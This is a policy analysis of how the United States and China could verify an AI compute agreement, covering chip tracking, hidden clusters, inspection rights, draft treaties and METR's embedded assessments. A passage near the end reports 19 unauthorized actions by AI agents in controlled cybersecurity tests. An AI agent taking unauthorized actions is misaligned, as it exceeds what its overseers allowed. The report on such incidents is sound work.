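Because of these difficulties, Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide many clusters of 5,000 chips each. Each cluster would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty clusters would contain 100,000 chips, and a government could easily afford the difference if dividing a training run among them made it 30% more expensive.

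Searching for buildings would also lead inspectors to many that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that non-AI computing used more than 80% of data center electricity. Some of those centers run classified government networks, so a state might resist inspections even if it had no AI chips there. By contrast, few factories make AI chips, and inspectors could register each chip before it was installed. Baker and colleagues treat inspections of suspected sites as only a supplement, partly because training can be spread over many small clusters. They expect chip records and whistleblowers to remain useful even then.

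Tracing chips from the factory has two important gaps. It misses chips that left before reliable records began, so the size of this untraced stock matters. It also depends on honest factory records, and the state being checked controls some of those factories. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated performance. American officials could trace exported Nvidia chips through Nvidia's records, but they could not trace Huawei's chips the same way. China would have the same problem with records held by American companies.

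Tracking chips and searching for undeclared sites work best together. Factory records show how many chips should exist, while images, power data and informants can reveal a site that the records omit. Scher and Thiergart also favor using both, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a state. That seems right for chips made after an agreement begins, but the verifier still has to search for older ones.

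### Why hidden chips become the first problem

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI systems require less compute. Inspectors who know where a chip is can still monitor it or, as a last resort, switch it off, and new chips come from a few factories. But a smaller hidden site gives off weaker signals and resembles many more ordinary buildings. A study they cite estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of other commercial buildings also use that much power.

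Hidden sites could shrink quickly. If better algorithms keep cutting compute needs threefold a year, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in just over two years, and the site's power use would fall from 10 megawatts to 1. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so a violator who could keep buying them would reach 1 megawatt in about a year and a half. Tracking new chips would therefore slow the shrinkage but not stop it. The problem would be worse if developers learned to train powerful models on ordinary gaming chips, which are far more numerous and which most proposals do not track.

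Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking depends on generous assumptions about the other two tasks. They assume that inspectors have continuous access to known chips and that governments will shut down any whose work nobody can verify. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If either government refused such access, monitoring known chips could fail before the search for hidden ones did. Even if both agreed, the regime would still have the weakness inspectors faced in Iraq. Without a way to find hidden facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten write, it "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

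## Why would a state refuse inspectors, and can its secrets be protected?

A government that complies with an agreement may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Inspectors might see things that would help a rival steal the government's technology, attack its facilities or win a later arms race. The problem is especially hard with AI, because the evidence of compliance is often stored on the same machines as the secrets.

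### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to stop building weapons. Building them is expensive and may leave neither side safer, so an agreement to stop should suit both. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but that leaves open why states rarely let their rivals inspect, which can remove the fear.

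Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other wants to know whether it is doing so. The second state rewards the first for complying and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. The agreement deters cheating only if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

(p + q(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, and q is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the cheater loses if the agreement ends, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. A successful attempt also ends the agreement, because the new weapon becomes known. (This version leaves out the model's discount for later payoffs.)

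Suppose a secret program costs 2 units and has a 10% chance of producing an advantage worth 100, while the agreement is worth 20. The expected gain from cheating is 8, and monitoring has to detect at least one in three unfinished attempts to deter cheating. If the advantage were worth 200, monitoring would have to detect about nine in ten. A technology that a state can develop quickly and that could decide a conflict therefore needs very close monitoring, and many governments see AI as such a technology.

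There is also an upper limit on the access a host can safely allow, because inspectors who look for banned weapons may learn where its other forces are weak. With enough of this information, the monitoring state would do better by attacking, or by arming to exploit those weaknesses, than by keeping the agreement. The host expects this and refuses. Suppose that access in the example becomes unsafe for the host once the detection rate passes 50%. The two states can then agree if the advantage is worth 100, but if it is worth 200, no level of access satisfies both of them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

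In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was cheating, the two states could always find an agreement, however tempting cheating was. They would not need to trust each other or have perfect monitoring. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm, as the United States and China can in AI.

The model assumes that monitoring produces no false alarms. A few would change little, but an agreement becomes harder to sustain as false alarms increase, because a state may be punished even if it complies. This matters for AI because power monitors can raise alarms during permitted work.

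### Refusals in practice

Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's work, argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also handled his personal security.

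American officials mostly mistook Iraq's obstruction of inspectors for a sign of hidden weapons, and the resulting doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating. But a state that is cheating can give the same reasons for keeping inspectors out as an honest one.

In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. Talks on limiting armies and air forces failed. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship.

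The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can overcome a state's refusal to allow inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks they asked for permanent access to only one missile factory, and designed a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one.

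Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections, even though their missiles were the same. Memoirs and Politburo records suggest they concluded that their generals wanted to hide waste and incompetence more than military secrets, and so thought they had less to lose. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A government that refuses inspectors today may therefore accept them later.

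### Where AI data centers fall

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by two features. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armies and industries use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. Some technologies changed over time, so the comparison covers 29 cases.

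| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements possible, often with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

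Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand box the "dead zone". Inspectors there need to look closely at technology that is connected to many of the state's other activities. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in this box was the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not provide for routine inspections.

Nuclear plants are easier to inspect because they are isolated from most other military activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry. But the inspectors would learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, and West Germany accepted them.

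Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and the differences will be in code that no government wants to disclose. This prediction extends their theory beyond the cases they studied, which cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components such as computer chips. They also discuss AI in general, not data centers.

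Data centers are a mixed case. The largest are easy to recognize, but their chips can do civilian or military work, so the terms of the agreement matter a great deal. A cap on training compute would apply to armed forces and companies alike, so inspectors would have to measure the size of a training run but not decide whether it was military. That moves a compute cap toward the top right-hand box, where states have reached agreements by restricting inspections, while a ban on particular military uses of AI would stay in the dead zone.

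The history of satellites suggests that states may find AI inspections harder to accept the longer they wait. In the 1960s, when satellites had few uses, the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspections. By the 1980s armies and businesses depended on satellites, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting them could create "an unacceptable risk". If armies and companies keep moving work onto AI chips, inspections of data centers will also expose more each year.

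### What an inspector might learn

Daley imagines a monitor who only wants to know whether a training run stayed below a threshold. The monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state could mobilize its computing power in a crisis, and where the bottlenecks are. The table lists other secrets that the methods in earlier sections could expose.

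| Secret | How an inspector might learn it | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying files, or tampering with monitoring equipment | Developers; security agencies |
| Training methods and data | Reading code, re-running parts of the training, interviewing staff | Developers |
| Customers' requests | Records of what a model received and produced | Customers; cloud companies |
| Military and intelligence work | Schedules, network traffic, restricted rooms | Armed forces; intelligence agencies |
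| Speed of mobilization | Spare capacity, breakdowns, connections between chips | Defense ministries |
| Physical weak points | Layout of power, cooling and guards | Site owners; security agencies |

Stolen weights would do unusual damage because a copied model works as soon as someone loads it onto enough chips, whereas a spy who obtains a missile design still has to build the missile. A single inspection could therefore give a rival a model that took its developer years and billions of dollars to create.

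Baker expects users of AI chips to oppose verification because they fear spies and saboteurs, but some developers want verification tools. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Supporting research is much easier than admitting a rival's inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop verification before technical limits do.

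The United States and China could also lose different things to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous for a state with a free press and privately owned sites, because outsiders already know much about it and the sites hold fewer state secrets. This description fits most American data centers better than Chinese ones. But American companies have some of the most valuable models to lose, and they often work for the government.

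### Hiding the secrets during a visit

Under managed access, the host may shield secrets unrelated to compliance. Past agreements often did this by restricting where and when inspectors could go. Vaynman and Volpe note that inspectors under the Korean armistice could count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited inspections by time and area. The INF Treaty ended its inspections after a set period.

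In a data center, the host could turn off screens, cover unrelated equipment and let inspectors read serial numbers in racks of their choice. That would work well for counting chips. But if the host could keep inspectors away from 5% of the racks at a site with 100,000 chips, it could hide 5,000 chips, more than enough for a training run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. The rules would have to require the host to account for covered racks in another way, such as by showing that they draw no power.

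Managed access is less useful for finding out what the chips compute, because the code and data that would prove compliance are the secrets the state wants to protect. An agreement can also exempt some places from inspection. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that Iran might have refused any agreement that opened the bases and that imperfect monitoring can still be enough.

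*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, recommends that states build AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. An inspector visiting a cluster in an industrial park would see less of what the state wants to hide than one who has to cross an air base to reach it. Careful siting protects secrets around the cluster but not the work on its chips, and it doesn't help with clusters already built near sensitive sites. If armies kept separate clusters that inspectors could never visit, those clusters would be the obvious place for a forbidden training run.

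An outside organization could also look at everything and report only whether the host complied. In principle, this removes the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. But Coe and Vaynman point out that the other state may doubt that the organization would report a violation, and the host may fear that spies have joined its staff, as they did in Iraq.

### Machines that answer only yes or no

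Instruments can sometimes check compliance while exposing fewer secrets than human inspectors would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector developed for the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 and permitted SS-25 missiles looked alike from the outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. The detector could tell them apart with little disruption to the host's work.

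Checking the warheads themselves has proved harder. An instrument must give inspectors confidence that a warhead is real while hiding its design, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes this as a long-standing challenge. American and Soviet negotiators mostly avoided it by verifying the destruction of missiles and bombers. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly count chips rather than examine models, though they would learn less.

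Privacy-preserving computation could also protect a state's secrets. As Lawfare explains, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. The program might check whether a training run exceeded the cap and return yes or no.

Even these answers can reveal a great deal if the verifier may keep asking. If it can choose a new threshold each time and ask whether the run was larger, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, and ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth. A daily report on whether a large run is in progress would reveal when each one began and ended. The two sides would therefore have to agree, before the first inspection, on which questions the verifier could ask and how often.

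### A data center that both sides trust

The program still has to run on a machine that neither side can corrupt. The Oxford report proposes using special-purpose devices in ordinary data centers to record evidence of what the chips are doing, then analyzing that evidence in a separate data center that both sides have inspected.

A check could follow the same steps as one with network taps, except that the host would send the selected data, encrypted, to the trusted site. The host must be sure that nothing else can leave the building, and the verifier must be sure that nobody can change the answer.

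The site could be fairly small. On the earlier figures, re-running 3% of ten training runs of 10^25 operations would take about 1,000 H100s over 90 days, while the original runs would need about 32,000. The two sides could examine 1,000 chips much more thoroughly than 32,000. They would also have to trust the recording devices in the host's data centers, but those could be much simpler than AI chips.

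The Oxford report assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work, and its scheme is meant to handle this. But both sides would have to vet the trusted site's hardware and code, which raises all the problems of hidden functions described earlier. They would also have to agree on where to put the site. If it were in a neutral country, each government would have to send its most valuable models abroad, protected only by encryption and the building's security.

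*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* avoids that journey by placing its isolated system inside the host's own facility. The draft also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, but treats them as a second choice until the methods mature. These are mathematical proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the host could prove a claim about its training without handing over the data.

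Companies have begun to test related ideas. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test AI models without exposing the questions in advance. The pilot is useful practice, but a treaty would need a system protected against two governments that might both try to break into it.

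### Filterability and the feedback loop

Daley proposes judging all these protections by a standard he calls filterability. The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, instead of relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see. The host should also be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on.

To test a system against this standard, technical experts would first state who might try to extract secrets and how. They would then measure what the system reveals beyond the agreed claim, including what a verifier could learn by asking repeatedly or combining the answers with other information. Even a seemingly harmless monthly compliance report could reveal when a laboratory planned to finish its next model if the verifier combined it with satellite images, power records and job advertisements. Better AI systems might also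 extract more from the same data years later, so Daley wants limits on how long the verifier may keep it.

Some evidence suggests that engineers can reduce these leaks. Daley cites an experiment that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. The experiment concerned minimal disclosure, meaning checks that reveal as little as possible beyond their result. He adds that this does not establish that leaks can be filtered from a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. Results from six separate tasks are weak evidence of what an intelligence agency could learn by combining thousands of results with its own sources. No agreement can control what the agency infers from those sources.

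Without such protection, Daley expects a feedback loop that the test ban talks partly followed. A state that fears spying limits access, its rival grows more doubtful, and the rival demands still more access. Opponents of an agreement can keep raising the standard of proof because deciding how much is enough is a political judgment.

A program that is better at spotting a forbidden training run in power readings may also reveal more about what the permitted runs were for, so the host might respond by releasing fewer readings. But limiting access can make violations easier to hide. With power readings alone, Kimpson and colleagues could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's declared capacity, compared with at most 5.9% under their tightest restrictions, which included re-running computations.

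Daley doesn't think anyone can break the loop, so his remedies are meant to slow it. Both sides would test proposed systems together before negotiating positions harden, and publish how much uncertainty remains. Anyone who wanted more access would then have to point to a weakness the tests had found. He also suggests starting with an agreement that requires states to declare and monitor large training runs but doesn't cap them. States might accept more uncertainty under that agreement, because if a violation went undetected they would lose some warning rather than their place in the race.

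### Would only one side comply?

Some critics think better protection for secrets would not solve the main problem with an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect the United States to obey an agreement and China to break it. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce the rules on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore them. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed both countries.

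They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. In a section that they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, they also argue that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), says in a general paper on arms control that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the process.

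Coe and Vaynman's model offers the most direct reply. If monitoring is good enough, a state doesn't need to trust its rival or its rival's courts, because it will discover cheating in time to respond. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about monitoring data centers, similarly argues that such a system has to assume distrust from the start. Unequal enforcement at home is therefore a reason to insist on inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States wanted inspections during the Cold War partly because its own society was much easier to observe than the Soviet Union's.

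Versailles is also weaker evidence against inspections than it seems. British and French records suggest that Allied supervision of German forces worked while it lasted. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other powers knew about the later violations and lacked the will to act. Inspections cannot create that will, and proof of a violation is of little use to a government that would ignore it, so this part of the objection stands.

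*Local detours on a narrow path*, another forum post, accepts that Chinese regulators are not independent but points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside them. This shows that foreign inspectors can work there, but it is an easy test because China openly has nuclear weapons and the inspectors don't have to establish that it isn't building them.

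Inspectors can count chips and can limit or check some of what the chips do, so the claim that computing can't be inspected is too broad. Model weights and talent are much harder to control. The argument about who gains from a slowdown is also harder to answer. Verification can show whether both sides are keeping an agreement but, as Daley concedes, it can't make the agreement attractive to a side that expects to win a permanent lead.

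Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, a policy that requires no Chinese consent. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. But they also describe serious evasion of the current controls, including a case in Singapore in which three men allegedly lied about where servers were going. An agreement could give the United States the right to look for the missing chips inside China, which export controls do not.

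### Views from China

Some Chinese researchers have publicly argued for verification. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, write in a November 2026 paper that verification could give China and the United States more confidence in shared safety commitments and more room to cooperate. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also want the two countries to develop verification methods through research that both trust, which could ease the suspicion that a device designed by one side contains hidden functions.

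The paper presents the group's joint view, so it doesn't show where Chinese and American views differ. It also doesn't commit either government. According to the paper, finding arrangements both sides can accept will require work with public authorities and industry, which would have to give inspectors access.

Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, opens *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* with a report from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cybersecurity tests. Dodge and Hochberg worry about what Chinese developers would hide, but a Chinese negotiator could use these incidents to demand access to American laboratories.

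## What rights would inspectors need, and who would they be?

Negotiators have to divide access into separate rights, each tied to something the verifier needs to establish. If an agreement promised only "access", the host would decide what the word meant. The host might let inspectors into a building but keep them away from the racks, or show them a log but refuse them a copy.

In their joint US-China paper of November 2026, Shih and colleagues examine how broad goals for AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". Their three ways of checking such claims are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, oversight-based checks would rely on people with authority to inspect, proof-based checks on evidence the host can produce without revealing its secrets, and infrastructure-based checks on monitoring built into chips, networks or data centers.

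Suppose a host claims that a cluster ran no training job above 10^24 operations last quarter. Under oversight, inspectors would read the training records and question the engineers. Under a proof-based approach, the host would commit to its records and let the verifier re-run random segments. Under an infrastructure-based approach, network taps would have recorded the cluster's traffic throughout the quarter. These approaches require overlapping rights. For example, someone has to install the taps, and someone has to confirm that the records cover every chip.

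### Seven rights

| Right | What it is for | What the agreement has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Enter declared sites | Counting chips, checking seals | How much notice inspectors give; who chooses the racks |
| Stay there | Watching chips and gates between counts | How many inspectors, in which rooms, for how long |
| Install and service equipment | Cameras, sensors, network taps | Who may attend repairs; what happens while a device is broken |
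| See records | Comparing training logs and purchases with the declaration | How far back the records go; whether copies can leave the site |
| Interview staff alone | Finding contradictions and undeclared sites | Who chooses the staff; how to protect them afterwards |
| Test models | Finding dangerous abilities | Whether testers can retrain the model or only send it queries |
| Enter suspected sites at short notice | Checking places the host never declared | Who approves the visit, how quickly and how often |

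Small gaps in an agreement's wording can matter a great deal. If a host could delay a technician for a week whenever a monitoring device failed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in the meantime, more than twice the lowest proposed cap. The right to interview employees is also weak if a government official can sit in, since few employees would contradict their government in front of one.

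### Declared sites in two draft treaties

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips at first, because its designers think robust verification probably requires it. Where inspectors could not verify what chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The host would therefore lose the use of the hardware in a dispute, for example if it refused to admit an inspector or fit a sensor. But a rival could abuse this rule to shut down permitted work by claiming it was unverifiable. The agreement would therefore need a technical standard for "verifiable" that neither government could change alone.

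*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty's drafters describe it as illustrative and say they are not experts in international law. It would create a new agency with a council, a technical staff and a conference of all member states.

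Both drafts would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The annotated treaty is especially specific about records. A state would report each supervised run to the agency before it started, with all the training code and an estimate of the operations needed. Agency staff could examine the data under supervision, in a system that logged their access and guarded against copying. They could also demand checkpoints, including the finished model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

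If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, although the agency could extend the deadline. This would protect developers from slow reviews, but the agency would need enough staff to examine reports in time. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so even a small laboratory might send in many reports a year. An overloaded agency would have to delay permitted research or let unexamined runs proceed.

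Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. To keep these facilities accessible, the draft suggests, for example, that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

### Demanding entry to a suspected site

*Article X*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, sets out a challenge inspection procedure for undeclared sites. The procedure starts when a member state asks for an inspection or the agency's own analysts bring evidence to the council. The council can seek more information, drop the matter or propose an inspection, which a majority of its members must approve. The host then has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from the agency or a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

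The council would have 15 members with one vote each, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could veto one. But the accuser would have to win those eight votes, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. A powerful state with enough allies on the council could therefore avoid inspection more easily under the AI treaty.

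MIRI's draft begins with a council of two members, the United States and China, which other states could join later. With two members, a majority decision to inspect would require the suspected state's vote. A two-member council would need a different rule, such as allowing each side to demand a fixed number of inspections without a vote.

The 24-hour deadline gives a violator some time to remove evidence. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers of eight chips each, which a prepared crew might be able to load onto trucks in a day. The watch on the exits is meant to prevent this, but it works only if officials are already close by. The host could also erase its logs. That would matter more at a declared site, where inspectors may need the logs to establish what the chips did, than at a secret cluster, where the unregistered chips are themselves a violation.

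Both the host and the accusing state must approve the members of the inspection team. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors to speed this up, but a host could still stall by striking names off after an accusation, so the treaty should make approval last for a fixed period. Article X also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each state, unless the council changes the number. If intelligence had narrowed the location of a hidden cluster to 40 equally likely buildings, inspectors would have an even chance of reaching it in the first year.

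Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization with three layers of verification. First, a global monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use, and voluntary reports from operators. Second, inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others after an anomaly or a request from a member state. Third, an unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger the right to a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation that a violator's powerful allies could discourage.

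How well this works depends on how often false alarms occur. If the network covered 1,000 sites and each produced one false alarm every five years, inspectors would make 200 unnecessary visits a year. That seems manageable, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. One false alarm per site each month would mean 12,000 visits a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating these triggers as remaining work.

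An automatic trigger also responds only to data the network receives. A secret site with its own generator and smuggled chips might not appear in any of the four sources. Automatic triggers are therefore suited to declared sites. Inspecting a suspected site would still require someone to present evidence from satellites, informants or spies.

Article X protects those sources of evidence too. It would bar member states from interfering with each other's national technical means or deliberately hiding activities from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment in past agreements, all of them between two states, so a treaty binding many states in this way would be new. Article X would also cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and require states to offer informants and their families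 asylum and safe travel documents. The accused state is the least likely to honor these promises, so asylum would help most those informants who could already leave the country.

### Rival inspectors or an international body

American inspectors in China would have every reason to report a violation, and Washington would believe them, but they are also the inspectors China would least like to admit. International inspectors might be easier to accept, but each government would have to trust an organization it did not control. Under the annotated treaty, the agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. It would then give all member states enough information to judge for themselves. Otherwise, Washington would have to take the agency's word that China's runs were legal.

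Scher and colleagues combine the two models. A technical body would coordinate verification for all members, while the United States and China would continue to check each other independently. Mixed teams could serve the same purpose at declared sites. Every team in China would include an American inspector, and every team in the United States a Chinese one, so each government would hear from someone it trusted. That would bring back some of the espionage risk, so hosts would probably limit mixed teams to counting chips and checking seals, and leave code and models to international staff or a mutually trusted data center.

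The host's own regulators would probably also take part. *Local detours on a narrow path* says that the IAEA's Chinese partners, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, both operate within ministries that the Communist Party leads. Such agencies can arrange entry and explain local records, but inspectors can't treat them as independent witnesses. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition between the two countries makes any talks on AI safety vulnerable to disputes over access, verification and security. Negotiators may therefore find it easier to begin with an escort arrangement that China already knows.

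Andersson Sundén and colleagues would prefer a new organization to giving the IAEA extra AI duties. They would model the new body on the chemical weapons inspectorate, which works closely with industry, and base its monitoring design on that of the nuclear test ban organization, whose network has 337 facilities.

To hire people who can assess advanced models, the organization would have to compete with industry pay. If it employed 100 of them at $1 million a year each, it would spend $100 million a year, two thirds of what the IAEA spent on all its verification in 2022. That is a lot for an international organization but little compared with the cost of the data centers. Even with enough money, an assessor who later joined an AI company would bring knowledge of its competitors. The organization could require a waiting period between the two jobs, but that would make recruitment even harder.

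The inspectorate would also become a target for spies. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, handles similar secrets on a small scale. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers have stolen a METR access key for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A treaty inspectorate would hold the secrets of several countries and have to withstand their intelligence agencies.

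### Outside assessors inside AI companies

The nearest working example of this kind of access is inside American AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the study, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

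In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive closer access, similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks.

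Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. A treaty would also have to limit how long a host could take to request redactions, because a forbidden training run might last only 90 days.

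The most revealing test so far concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. The test took about half a working year of one person's time, so an inspectorate that had to answer 100 questions of this size each year would need about 50 such specialists.

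METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered,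 and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories described above. More of the evidence might have been released under the newer terms, but those also protect details of model architecture, and it is unclear how much of the redacted evidence concerned them.

Access let METR learn something the public could not. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in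 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

So the assessors learned a great deal, while everyone else had to rely on their judgment. A public that considers METR honest may accept that, but a government would be much less likely to accept it if the host were its rival. If an international inspector announced that China had complied but had redacted most of the evidence, American critics of the agreement would point to the redactions, whatever the inspector thought of them. A treaty could let the host keep evidence from the public but not from a small group of cleared officials on the other side. It could also give an independent panel the final decision on redactions.

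This experience provides little evidence about hosts that want to deceive. These companies invited the assessors, agreed to the terms and can presumably end the arrangement, and they benefit if outsiders trust them. After an earlier review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the process. The assessors also came from a nonprofit in the same country as the companies. Direct access between competitors has been harder to arrange, even for products that anyone can use. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that earlier in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models.

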